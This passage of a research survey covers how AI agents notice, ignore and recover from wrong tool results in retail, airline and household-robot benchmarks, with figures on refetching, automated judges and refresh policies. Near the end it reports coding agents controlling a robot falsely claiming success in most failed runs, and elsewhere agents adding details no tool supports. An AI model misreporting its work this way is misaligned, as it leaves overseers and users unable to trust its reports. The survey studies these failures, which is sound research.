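The wrong return date shows that agents can fail to act on contradictory evidence even when it is in the same message as the error. The model may not detect the contradiction, or it may detect it but continue as before.

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, looked for both with the small model Qwen3-8B in the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They measured how surprising the model found a tool result $x$, given a context $c$, as the average over its $|x|$ tokens (pieces of text):

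$$S(x \mid c) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\log P(x \mid c).$$

They calculated how hard the tool result was to predict, once with only the tool's schema as context and once with the whole history. The second figure minus the first measures how well the result fits the history. A correct result is usually easier to predict with the history, which makes the difference negative, while a contradiction should raise it towards zero.

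When Xu and colleagues replaced a payment identifier with one that did not belong to the customer, the difference rose in 30 of 37 cases. In all 30, the correct identifier had already appeared word for word in the history. The difference did not rise consistently when they changed an order's status, and the model often had to infer that contradiction from the shop's policy or the customer's description. The impossible return date resembles the changed status, because the agent has to reason about the order of two dates.

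Registering the contradiction often did not change the model's next action. Xu and colleagues examined cases where the next action was not already almost certain. The wrong payment identifier changed the most likely next action in none of 16 such cases, the wrong status in 6 of 20, and an error message in 15 of 22. These figures cover one small model and mostly a single decision, so a larger model might well react differently or later in the run.

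Evidence against a tool result can also come from what the model learned in training. *SSCBench* does not count this as counterevidence, but *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* measures its effect with 14 models. When web searches returned a believable wrong value, the models put it in their final answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. When a code executor returned wrong sums, the rate was 35.5% overall and 33.5% on questions the models had answered correctly without the tool, so knowing how to solve the problem hardly helped.

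When two Qwen models gave the code executor's wrong number as their answer, they had usually noticed the conflict. Their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and the correct number in 73% and 64%. Across the search and code tasks, only 4.2% of answers that contained a wrong value warned the user. An agent writing "this result looks odd" in its reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it has dropped the value. In simulated household tasks, agents similarly hold on to wrong beliefs after physical feedback, which *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) calls belief inertia.

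Instructing agents to compare sources does not reliably solve the problem either. In *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the agents' policy required them to reconcile a contact list with a contact history before sending anything. The user asked for an expired contact record although a current one existed. Human-checked success rates over 74 such tasks ranged from 23% for gpt-oss-120b to 80% for Gemini-3-Flash. In 93 retail tasks where the customer gave a name that did not match the account, the nine models' success rates ranged from 12% to 73%. The conflict lay partly in the user's request, so these rates do not transfer directly to tool errors, but the agents could access the necessary evidence in every task.

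### Avoiding, revising and repairing an error

Researchers use the word "recovery" for several achievements, which He and colleagues call prevention, revision and repair. Prevention means the agent avoids the first wrong use of a value. Revision means it uses the value but later stops believing it, and repair means it undoes what it has already done because of the value. Their results show that success at one of these can be a poor indicator of success at another.

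All 27 agents that received late evidence against the false success report had relied on it, but 26 no longer endorsed it at the end. Of the 17 that relied on the report despite early evidence against it, 14 still endorsed it at the end. Judging agents only by their final belief would make those that checked too late look far better than those that had checked in time.

This does not mean that late evidence is more convincing, because the 17 runs contain only agents that had already passed over the evidence once. Agents that heeded it never adopted the report. Agents in the late group had made their claim first and then read an unchanged reservation, which directly contradicted it. With the swapped option, late evidence was much less effective, and 20 of 32 agents still endorsed the wrong option at the end. That contradiction is less obvious, since an agent has to match an item to its variant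 rather than find the old flight still in the reservation.

*SSCBench* does not measure whether an agent repairs the error once it stops believing the success report. The agent may tell the customer that the change failed, request the change again, or do neither. In the lamp example, an agent can learn that the lamp is black and say so while the exchange for a brass one remains in the shop's database.

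Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when an agent's history doesn't match the outside world. In their first experiment, an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. They froze 319 of these runs and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from different versions of the history, always with the wrong value still in the grid. They looked at the next two or three entries that still needed correct values and counted how many were correct at the end.

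| Version of the history | Share correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| With a note that contained no information | 50.6% |
| With a truthful note naming the mistake and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The rewritten history contained the correct value and no trace of the mistake, yet agents did worse with it than with the original history. A plausible reason is that it marked the entry as finished, so the agent had no reason to return to it. That cannot fully explain the drop in performance, because more of the drop came from other entries than from the rewritten one. The truthful note also differed from the rewritten history in several ways, including its position and apparent author, so truthfulness alone does not explain the difference in results between them.

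The result suggests a risk in correcting an agent's false belief by editing its history. Replacing "brass" with "black" would make the history accurate about the lamp, but it might also hide why the order needs attention.

A second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues comes closer to the false success report. They stopped agents in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, just after a change to a database. They then varied independently whether the change was really in the database and whether the tool's reply reported success or failure. Over 65 tasks, the same two models completed the following shares:

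| State of the database | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change is present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

A false report of success lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 10. After a false report of success, agents made the request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change had really been made. Something they observed later, or the way they resumed the task, must have led many of them to repeat it. However, only the failure message stated outright that no data had changed, so the two replies differed in more than their accuracy.

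False reports of failure caused a different kind of damage, because the agent's repair created a new error. In 40 of the tasks, the original change had added a row to a database. After a false report that this had failed, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success. Adding the row again was a sensible response to the report the agent had received.

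*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examines a related danger, in which a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. This is an explicit failure because the agent receives an error, but the agent can't tell from the error whether the change took effect. With two small Llama models, a program that repeated failed calls produced duplicate effects, such as charging a customer twice, in 53% of trials. In five workflows whose services had no protection against repeated requests, it did so in all 400 trials. Sah and colleagues had to record every change that reached the outside service, because checking only the agent's last message or final belief would have missed the duplicates.

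An error can also be resolved without any sign that the agent noticed it, so the lack of such a sign does not prove that the error remains. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites, and recorded when an agent recognised an error separately from when the error was resolved. Agents resolved 725 of the errors, 172 of them without any sign that they had recognised a mistake. In these cases the problem went away as the agent continued the task, as when an agent stops switching between two product pages and picks the right one. These were mostly the agents' own errors rather than wrong tool results.

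### How well automated judges find the first wrong use

Reading hundreds of runs by hand is slow, so researchers want a program that decides whether an agent adopted an error and at which step. A study by He and colleagues compared several automated methods with human labels for 120 faulty runs. In 88 of these, the agent had adopted the error and the reviewers could identify the first wrong use.

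An LLM judge that received the run, the tools' schemas and the service policy named the exact step in 34% of the 88 runs. When He and colleagues also told it which value was wrong and what would refute it, it named the exact step in 49%. AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing failed agent runs, reached 51% with similar information. These percentages count missing answers as errors. A method that looked for violations of the database's usual patterns never found the exact step, but it raised an alarm within one step of it in 51% of the runs.

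The judges were better at deciding whether adoption had happened at all. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported adoptions that are correct with the share of actual adoptions found, was 0.64 for the LLM judge without the extra information and 0.82 with it. But this partly reflects detection of the fault itself rather than of the agent's reliance on it. The judge with the extra information wrongly reported adoption in 16 of the 20 runs in which an agent had received a wrong value and not adopted it, compared with only 5 of the 32 runs without a planted fault.

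Accuracy also depended on the fault. AgentRx located the first wrong use in 90% of the payment cases and 10% of the return-date cases. The start of a failure is also harder to find in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* reports that five automated methods identified the exact step where a failure began in 30.4 to 36.4% of the runs in Who&When, but in only 2.8 to 13.2% of the much longer runs in the new benchmark.

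AgentRx's most serious weakness is that it misses most adoptions when no counterevidence appears. It detected 93% of adoptions with early counterevidence and 90% with late counterevidence, but only 9% of those with none, because nothing in the log contradicted the agent. If these rates held for the 101 adoptions of the false success report, AgentRx would find about 40 of the 44 in which the agent saw the unchanged reservation, and about 5 of the 57 in which the agent never checked it.

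## Wrong object locations and outdated observations in household tasks

An airline agent can finish its work without re-reading the reservation, but a household robot that wrongly believes a mug is in a certain cabinet will find it missing when it goes there to fetch it. The trip uses up steps, though, and the robot may conclude that its action failed rather than that the location was wrong. It may also have done something irreversible by then.

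### An invented example: the mug in cabinet 2

Much of the evidence comes from ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated homes. *PACE* (2026) describes its rules. The agent types commands such as "go to" and "open", carries at most one object, and learns what a cabinet contains only by going there and opening it if necessary. When the game doesn't accept a command, it displays "Nothing happens." and still counts the step. The agent gets no partial credit.

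Suppose a user of such a robot wants a mug put on the desk. The robot's map lists the mug in cabinet 2, but somebody has moved it to the countertop. The kitchen has ten places that could hold a mug. The robot opens cabinet 2 and sees only a glass. It can now search elsewhere, try cabinet 2 again, or take the glass.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a simple rule for updating beliefs in ALFWorld after an unsuccessful search. Let $b_i$ be the probability that the mug is in place $i$. If place $j$ turns out not to hold it, $b_j$ falls to zero and the others grow in proportion:

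$$b_i' = \frac{b_i}{1 - b_j} \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

If the other nine places were equally likely before, each now has a 1/9 chance of holding the mug, however confident the robot was that it was in cabinet 2. If the robot searches them in random order, it finds the mug at the fifth on average, which makes six checks including cabinet 2. With no map entry, it would have checked 5.5 of the ten places on average, so the wrong location adds only half a check for an agent that follows this rule.

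The rule assumes that the robot sees everything in the cabinet. Suppose instead that it misses a mug one time in five, and that it was 90% sure of cabinet 2 beforehand. After one unsuccessful look, the probability that the mug is there is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1} \approx 0.64.$$

It then makes sense to look again rather than repeat the command "take mug from cabinet 2", because the game will return "Nothing happens." each time. An agent that interprets this message as a failed grasp could use up its steps retrying.

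An agent can also forget that it has already inspected a location. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot agent had picked up a dog figurine and had to put it on a desk with a black handle. It went back and forth between two desks for eight moves without trying to put the figurine down. The agent was working from a summary of its history, which no longer included that it had inspected both desks.

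Taking a similar object by mistake is harder to correct, because the agent is then holding the wrong thing. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) reports an ALFWorld run in which the agent had to put a soap bottle in the toilet but took the wrong object. A program reset the game to the moment before the mistake, which can't be done in a real kitchen, and kept notes on what the agent had already searched. The agent then skipped the first two cabinets and found the soap bottle on the countertop.

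Seeing an empty location can be enough to change an agent's belief about where it left an object. In a run from *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026), an agent collecting remote controls brought the second one to an armchair and saw nothing there. It concluded that it had put the first in a cabinet by mistake and decided to fetch it.

Many ALFWorld mistakes can be reversed this way, but the agent may not have enough steps left to do it. *EnactToM* (2026), a test of cooperation between household agents, includes a run in which one agent guessed that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 40 and asked a second agent to put it there. Six turns after the second agent had done so, a third asked for the frame to go elsewhere, but by then the second agent had used up its messages and the episode was ending.

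### Wrong locations that stay in the map

A robot that finds no mug in cabinet 2 doesn't automatically correct its map. *HSGNav* (2026) tested two versions of a robot that searches for objects people keep moving. One deleted location records that a search had disproved. The other kept them, though it still made new observations and checked them. The two versions did equally well after the first move, but by the third, the robot found its target 78.4% of the time with deletion and 60.8% without. Keeping old records lowered its success rate even when the target hadn't moved again, from 76.5% to 52.9%.

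In *CarryOn* (2026), when a robot sees something new, a checking program rejects its next plan unless the plan updates the stored scene. In one example, the stored scene showed a Rubik's cube on a garage bench, but the cube was on the dining table. The robot checked the bench, corrected the record, found the cube and stored its new location. At the next request, it went straight to the table.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) compares two robot systems: DynaMem, which removes outdated parts of its map when a depth camera shows free space there, and OK-Robot, whose map is static. In changing surroundings, DynaMem picked up and delivered objects successfully 70% of the time and OK-Robot 30%. But even DynaMem's map keeps a moved object at its old location until the robot looks there again.

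Going to an object's stored location is more likely to reveal a wrong location than a wrong label. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studied robots that misidentify objects because an attacker has put a misleading sticker in the scene. In several runs, the robot stored the wrong label in its map, explored for several seconds, then returned and picked up the wrong object, relying on the stored label instead of looking again. The object was where the map placed it, so arriving there did not reveal the mistake.

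### Can a model catch the detector's mistake?

Sun and colleagues tested this in 2024 on ALFRED, the household-instruction benchmark that ALFWorld takes its tasks from. They used a robot program in which an object detector labels the camera image and an action planner uses the robot's map to choose the next movement, so a labelling mistake reaches the planner.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models that read both text and images, accept or reject 214 detector outputs and 490 planner outputs, given the camera image and the state of the task. A detector output was acceptable if it was right about every object that mattered to the task. A planner output was acceptable if the proposed action would succeed. They tried four prompts: one without a warning, one warning that the tool can err, one that added a confidence score, and one that listed common mistakes. The table gives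 the range of F1 scores, out of 100, across these prompts.

| Output judged | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, immediate verdict | 66–68 | 56–62 |
| Detector, reasoning first | 66–69 | 65–67 |
| Planner, immediate verdict | 40–44 | 49–63 |
| Planner, reasoning first | 52–60 | 62–65 |

These scores are less impressive than they may look, because a judge that rejects every output gets an F1 score of 67 for rejections when half of the outputs deserve rejection. The models did lean towards rejecting. They recognised faulty detector outputs more easily when those outputs contained more mistakes, but they also rejected many harmless ones. For example, a robot that followed their advice would have stopped because of mislabelled bread on the counter. The models also did very badly on outputs with no mistakes.

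In the planner results, the history helped one model work out why the robot had failed to open a microwave. The failed attempts alternated with successful moves forward, and the model inferred that the robot had been standing too far away. Simple forward moves were harder to judge than actions on objects because the model could use only the spacing of obstacles.

Sun and colleagues tested detection at a single step and did not let the robot continue after each verdict, so the scores can't show how many tasks would have failed because of an undetected mistake. Both models are also long out of date.

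The damage from a misplaced object depends on how far off the position is. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, gave the planner of a simulated robot arm a view of the table that was half a second old. The block was still falling then, so its reported position was 2.5 centimetres too high. The gripper's tolerance masked the error, and a planner using the model Llama-3 did exactly as well as a fixed script. In another condition, Joy shifted the arm's target positions by about 7 to 26 centimetres, out of its reach, and neither planner ever placed the block correctly. Each condition had only 15 runs per planner, all on the same tabletop task.

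### One outdated observation in ALFWorld

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), the group that studied false claims in conversation memory, followed the error to the end of the task in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. They ran the model Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld tasks, with a limit of 49 model turns and 64 actions. For each task, they first recorded a normal run. They then altered one observation a quarter of the way through that run, left the simulated home unchanged, and let the agent continue.

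The altered observation was either a notice that the observation was unavailable or a copy of the one from one or two actions earlier. In the soap-bottle run, the agent opened cabinet 1 and saw a candle and a cloth, went to cabinet 2, which was closed, and opened it to find two candles. If the last observation had been replaced with a copy from two actions earlier, the agent would have read the contents of cabinet 1 again. With a copy from one action earlier, it would have read that cabinet 2 was closed, as if the command to open it had failed.

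Xiao and colleagues tested 75 tasks that they had set aside for evaluation:

| Altered observation | Tasks solved | Success rate | Share of original success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 81.33% | 1.00 |
| Missing | 54 | 72.00% | 0.89 |
| One step old | 51 | 68.00% | 0.84 |
| Two steps old | 45 | 60.00% | 0.74 |

When one observation was two steps out of date, the agent lost 16 of its 61 successes. That is a much smaller loss than in RITE, which placed faults in values chosen because they mattered. This experiment altered whatever the agent saw at a fixed point, and later observations were correct.

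### Why outdated information cost more than missing information

By the calculation for the mug, a wrong location should be hardly worse than no location. An outdated observation can do more harm, because it can make the agent rule out the cabinet that holds the mug. Suppose the mug is in cabinet 3, and the agent opens that cabinet but reads the old contents of cabinet 2. It crosses cabinet 3 off the list and has no reason to return, whereas it would discover a wrong location when it looked there. If the observation were missing, the agent would at least know that it hadn't seen inside.

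Xiao and colleagues did not test this explanation. A copy from two actions earlier may also be more convincing than a copy from one action earlier. An agent searching closed cabinets alternates between going to a cabinet and opening it, so the older text has the form the agent expects. The agent could still notice the mismatch, because ALFWorld's messages name the cabinet.

Some parts of the ranking are less certain than others. The results for missing and one-step-old observations differ by only three tasks, which could easily be chance. The gap between missing and two-step-old observations is nine tasks, a stronger sign that false content does more harm than just losing the true content. All these results come from one small model and one way of telling it that an observation is missing.

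*PRISM* (2026) found a similar order with GPT-5.2 on 45 simulated household tasks. Hiding a fifth of the visible objects from the agent lowered its success rate by two points, to 72%, and hiding two fifths lowered it to 64%. Letting a vision model identify the objects lowered success more, mainly because the model's errors were systematic. If an object is missed at random, the agent may see it after moving closer, but a vision model that consistently mistakes one object for another will probably repeat the error.

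Robots can tolerate missing information only in small amounts. In *In-Context VLA* (2026), a robot that relied on an object detector succeeded at 96.4% of its manipulation tasks when the detector worked, 87.3% when it failed 30% of the time and 70.6% when it failed 60% of the time.

The harm from outdated locations grows when the agent can't test them safely. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) used a grid of 64 squares, some of them ice and others fatal holes. The agent received a memory describing every square, and then some squares changed. When the changes were clustered, about 14% of the memory entries were wrong. The agent could also see the whole current grid as text, so it could have noticed every wrong entry.

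| Model | Deaths with outdated memory | Deaths without memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 8.0% |

GPT-4o's fatal runs with outdated memory averaged 8.5 steps, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones, so it was often walking straight into a hole marked as safe in its memory. Entering the hole exposes the error but also ends the run.

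This shows that false information can do harm even when an agent also has a correct and current observation. It doesn't quite compare wrong information with missing information, because the agents without a memory could read everything they needed from the grid. The unfiltered memory didn't always do harm, though. When the squares changed during the run instead of before it, GLM-5.1 reached the goal slightly more often with that memory (96.8%) than without any (93.2%).

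When GPT-4o first checked the memory against the grid and discarded entries it judged outdated, its death rate fell to 31.6%. In some of the remaining deaths, the agent stepped into a hole even though the check had already removed the false entry for that square.

### Rescue and harm from a fresh look

An obvious remedy for an outdated observation is to look again. Xiao and colleagues tested a refresh, in which the program runs an extra "look" command and adds the result to the history. If the agent has moved since the altered observation, the new look shows its current surroundings, so a refresh isn't always a refetch.

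They split each run at the same point into one branch with a refresh and one without, which gave a paired comparison for the refresh itself. A rescue is a task that succeeds only with the refresh, and a harm is one that succeeds only without it. Like the risk difference, the average effect is a difference between two rates, here the rescue rate minus the harm rate.

An average gain of seven tasks could mean seven rescues and no harms, or 17 rescues and 10 harms. It was the latter in the main group of 106 tasks:

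| Observation before the refresh | Rescues | Harms | Effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps old | 17 | 10 | +6.60 (−2.83 to 16.04) |
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.77 (−9.43 to 0.94) |

Neither effect is clearly different from zero. In a second group of 100 tasks, the refresh raised success by 4 points after outdated observations and made no net difference after correct ones. The refresh helped more after wrong observations in both groups, but the evidence from the second group is weak because the interval for the 4-point difference runs from −5 to 14.

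An immediate refresh after a correct observation lowered success by 6.45 points (interval 2.15 to 11.83). Even a true observation can do harm, because the extra look uses up a step and any new text in the history can send a model down another path. Some of those paths fail, just as a second clean run may fail where the first succeeded. The analysis also covered only the 93 tasks that the agent had solved in the normal run. The branch without a refresh repeated that success, so the refresh could make tasks fail but had no failed tasks to rescue.

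The timing of the refresh also made some difference. In the same 93 tasks, a refresh one action after an outdated observation rescued 15 tasks and harmed four, a net gain of 11. An immediate refresh had a net gain of only seven.

### What the agent gains if it can't see the result

To find out which part of the refresh helped, Xiao and colleagues compared it with two alternatives on a separate set of 67 tasks. One carried out the look but hid the result from the agent. The other asked the agent to reconsider its plan without looking. The figures are percentage-point changes in success rate compared with leaving the agent alone.

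| Intervention | Correct observation, immediately | Two-step-old observation, four actions later |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh | −8.96 | +13.43 |
| Refresh with hidden content | −5.97 | +10.45 |
| New plan without a look | −14.93 | +1.49 |

After outdated observations, the full refresh rescued ten tasks. The refresh with hidden content rescued eight of those ten and one other. In the 65 tasks that received both interventions, the full refresh's advantage was 3.08 points, with an interval from −4.62 to 10.77. The new information may therefore help a little, but most of the rescues didn't depend on it.

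Part of the reason may be the delay, because four actions after the error, the agent often can't tell what was in the earlier cabinet by looking at its current surroundings. An interruption may also get the agent to stop repeating an unproductive approach. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found something similar with a mechanical puzzle whose parts block one another. In a simulation with GPT-4o, they sometimes told the agent the opposite of what its last action had achieved. The agent solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials when the reports were accurate and about 2.85 times as often when 40% of them were false.

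GPT-4o learned nothing about the puzzle from the false reports, but it was less likely to repeat a sequence of three or more actions when it received them. Trials with fewer of these loops succeeded more often. Zenkri and Brock treat the loops as a possible explanation, and each noise level had only 30 trials. Xiao and colleagues' result fits this explanation only in part, since asking for a new plan also interrupts the agent but rescued hardly any tasks on balance.

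Agents in ALFWorld often fail for reasons other than a missing fact. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested fast models that pick the next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. Each model chose an action and separately answered factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. For the six most accurate of the 18 systems, 73 to 85% of the wrong choices came when the model had answered every factual question correctly. On ALFWorld, telling a model called JEV the next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it correct facts raised it by at most 5.

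### Refreshing only when it is likely to help

Because a refresh can rescue a task or harm it, Xiao and colleagues built a policy, the Causal Intervention Router, that decides when to use one. It estimates three probabilities from the history so far: that the agent has received a faulty observation, that the task will succeed without a refresh ($p_0$), and that it will succeed with one ($p_1$). The estimates draw on signals such as repeated actions, commands that had no effect, how novel the observations are, and whether they match the actions before them.

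From the last two probabilities, the policy calculates

$$u = (1 - p_0)\,p_1 - \lambda\, p_0\,(1 - p_1).$$

The first product is high when the agent would probably fail without the refresh and succeed with it, and the second when the reverse is true. The weight $\lambda$ is 2, so a likely harm counts double. Rearranging $u \geq 0$ gives a simpler form of the rule:

$$\frac{p_1}{1 - p_1} \;\geq\; 2 \cdot \frac{p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

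The predicted odds of success with a refresh must be at least double the odds without one. For example, a 50% chance of success must rise to at least 67%, and an 80% chance to at least 89%. The probability that an observation was faulty must also be at least 0.876, and the risk of failure must reach a small minimum. The policy checks these conditions one, two and four actions after the possible fault and refreshes at most once.

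Xiao and colleagues fitted the policy on the 93 solved tasks and tested it on the 75 others:

| Observation | Success without refresh | Success with the policy | Gain in points (95% interval) | Rescues / harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.33% | 81.33% | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0 / 0 |
| Missing | 72.00% | 73.33% | 1.33 (0.00 to 4.00) | 1 / 0 |
| One step old | 68.00% | 69.33% | 1.33 (0.00 to 4.00) | 1 / 0 |
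| Two steps old | 60.00% | 69.33% | 9.33 (1.33 to 17.33) | 9 / 2 |

In the worst condition, the policy recovered seven of the 16 tasks lost to the outdated observation. It refreshed in 31 of that condition's 75 runs, and in 20 of those 31 the refresh changed nothing. It didn't intervene in any run with correct observations, so the interval for those runs is zero, but this doesn't prove that it would never interfere with a correct run outside the sample.

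Across all four conditions, success rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, a gain of 3.00 points (interval 0.67 to 5.67). Three quarters of these runs contained a planted fault, so the overall gain would be far smaller in a home where observations are nearly always correct.

It is also unclear whether predicting the outcome adds much beyond spotting the fault. A simpler policy refreshed whenever an observation looked suspicious, which was about as often as the full policy did. It gained 2.00 points, with six rescues and no harms. The 1.00-point difference between the two policies has an interval from −0.67 to 2.67. Both might do worse elsewhere, because the planted observations were exact copies of earlier ones, which made them easier to spot. If a map newly placed the mug in the wrong cabinet, checking for repeated observations would not catch the error.

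### Robots that wrongly report arrival or success

A robot can also receive false reports about its own movements. *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in a text simulation of 161 search, inspection and interaction tasks. In some cases, the navigation tool reported arrival when the robot was at the wrong viewpoint, or the robot's position jumped without notice. Other faults were open failures, such as a timeout or a blocked route.

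The agent chooses among ready-made skills, such as navigating to an object or photographing it. A separate program checks each skill's conditions while the skill runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Success without faults | Success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 51.6% | 42.2% |
| 9 billion | 54.7% | 52.4% |
| 27 billion | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| 122 billion | 67.7% | 59.2% |

The faults lowered success by 2.3 to 9.4 points. Hübel and colleagues pooled silent and open faults, so these figures don't isolate the harm done by a false arrival. The smallest drop may be partly chance, since another set of fault-free runs with the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 58.0% of the time.

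Detailed error messages helped the agent even without planted faults. When Hübel and colleagues reduced the feedback on a failed skill to its name and status, success fell by 2 to 6 points. Including the reason a grasp failed can help a robot tell whether a mug is slippery or missing.

Text simulations also leave out errors that cameras and motors introduce. Hübel and colleagues repeated 39 of the tasks in Habitat, a 3D simulator, using four kinds of agent with a 9-billion-parameter model. Of the 293 runs that had succeeded in text, 168 (57.3%) also succeeded in Habitat. In one run with no planted fault, two of the robot's vision tools disagreed about whether a wallet was visible in the same image, and the agent repeatedly tried and failed to photograph it.

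Household agents often respond when an action obviously fails. *From Language to Action* (2026) reports that agents made new plans without human help after trying to put an object in an occupied space or pick one up with a full hand. Sometimes, though, the agent made up part of the situation and wrongly concluded that it had recovered.

An agent controlling a robot can also falsely claim success when its camera images show that the task failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled a simulated robot in 30 tasks. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A check identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's using only the last camera images the agents had already received.

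In a further comparison, telling the agent which actions had failed did little to change this. The share of failed runs that ended with the agent claiming success fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0%, but the robot didn't complete more tasks.

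## How often agents notice, re-check and recover

A robot that looks for a mug in the wrong cabinet sees that it isn't there. An agent that has read a wrong value in a database rarely gets such a clear sign. To recover, it usually has to notice that the value may be wrong, find the right one, use it instead and still finish the task. The most direct way to find the right value is to call the producer again (a refetch).

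### The recovery chain in RITE

Conditions in RITE favor recovery, because fetching a value again returns the correct one. Zhang and colleagues count an error as noticed only if the agent both names the anomaly and acts on it. By that standard, the ten models noticed between 20.8% (Qwen3.5-122B) and 33.6% (Claude-Opus-4.8) of the silent errors, and between 46.8% and 59.4% of the open failures.

These figures are more reliable than RITE's success rates. In the human review of 100 runs, the majority verdict matched the automatic label 87 times for noticing and 76 times for task success.

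Most agents that noticed an error did not go back to its source. The table shows what happened in the 1,575 usable runs with a silent error. Its first count is estimated from the models' average noticing rate.

| Stage | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent noticed the error | about 378 | 24% |
| Agent called the producer again | 147 | 9.3% |
| Producer's latest reply matched the correct value | 87 | 5.5% |

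In the other 60 runs with a refetch, the latest reply matched neither the correct value nor the planted one. Some of these agents may have changed the call's arguments. A refetch returned the correct value in 87 runs, and a single call was enough in 85 of them.

Agents that noticed the error succeeded in 65.5% of runs when they refetched and 38.7% when they didn't. The higher figure is not far below the 71.6 to 82.7% that the models achieved when they had the correct value all along. But the agents chose whether to refetch, so the 27-point difference may partly reflect easier tasks or errors that were easier to check. GLM-5.2 refetched in only 7.1% of its runs and had the lowest Retention, but across the eight open-weight models the correlation between refetching and Retention could be due to chance (0.49, p = 0.22).

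### Success without noticing

Some runs succeeded although the agent never noticed the error. After a silent error, every model solved the task more often than it noticed the error. GPT-5.5, for example, noticed the error in 28.0% of runs and solved the task in 36.3%. Even if it solved every task in which it noticed the error, it must have solved the task without noticing in about 8% of runs.

The averages give a better estimate. Across the ten models, 32.8% of runs succeeded and agents noticed the error in 24%. If all 147 refetches came from agents that had noticed, about 39% of those agents refetched. The success rate without noticing, $s_0$, then follows from

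$$0.328 = 0.24\,(0.39 \times 0.655 + 0.61 \times 0.387) + 0.76\,s_0,$$

which gives $s_0 \approx 0.28$. Out of 100 runs, about 21 succeeded without noticing and 12 after noticing, and only six of those 12 included a refetch. Most successes therefore bypassed the recovery chain.

Masking explains some of the 21 successes. GLM-5 classified 21 of the 167 planted values as ones that would not change the result. Even if every run with such a value had succeeded without the agent noticing the error, those runs would account for fewer than 13 of the successes.

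In other runs, the agent may have obtained the right information without commenting on it. It rarely did so by refetching, since the producer's latest reply was correct in only 0.3% of the runs where the agent didn't notice the error. It could instead have used another tool, relied on other facts in its history or worked out the answer itself.

In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) observed such quiet corrections in mathematics. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 problems and replaced one tool result per run with a plausible wrong one. In two of their set-ups, the agent could choose whether to call a checking tool. The transcripts of 31 runs in these set-ups contained no check, not even a repeated calculation, but 12 of those runs ended with the right answer. The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, whereas an agent often can't handle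 a customer's order without one.

Labelling mistakes probably explain little of these results. In RITE's human review, reviewers rejected only two of the 69 answers that GLM-5 had accepted. They judged that the agent noticed the error in 47 of the 100 runs, compared with 46 according to the automatic labels.

### How agents lose a corrected value

Zhang and colleagues also read runs that failed even though a refetch had returned usable evidence. They describe three patterns but not how often each occurred.

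An agent may replace the evidence with a rule of its own, which is called reasoning overwrite. An agent can also recover from an error without ever questioning the wrong result, as Qwen3.6-35B did in one run. It had to find the last interaction in the opening stage of a live stream and judge its sentiment, but a planted error had shifted the start and end times by 140 seconds. The agent's next call failed because the request also lacked the stream's identifier. To get the identifier, the agent again called the tool that had supplied the times, and this time the tool returned the correct times as well.

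It then fetched 482 comments, including one from the exact second the interval ended. The tools returned no speech and no division of the stream into stages, so the agent decided that the opening must have lasted ten minutes. It reported a reaction from about a minute after the start as the last interaction, even though it already had the correct end time and the right comment in its history.

In lossy selection, the agent distorts the evidence while choosing from it. One agent recovered two groups of topics and merged them, although its instructions were to select one.

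In unsupported synthesis, the agent uses the corrected value but adds claims that no tool result supports. For example, some agents reported a viewer's interests correctly but invented details about how long the viewer had watched. GLM-5 grades strictly and fails such answers. Since this can also happen without a planted error, some of the losses after a refetch are ordinary failures that the planted error didn't cause.

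### Transient and persistent faults

Calling a tool again helps only if the tool returns a better result the next time. A transient fault disappears on a later call, but a persistent fault affects every call to the same tool.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds with open and silent errors, running nine models on 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. The table shows how often agents recovered when the prompt warned them that tools might fail. The figures for silent errors are calculated from the gaps the paper reports.

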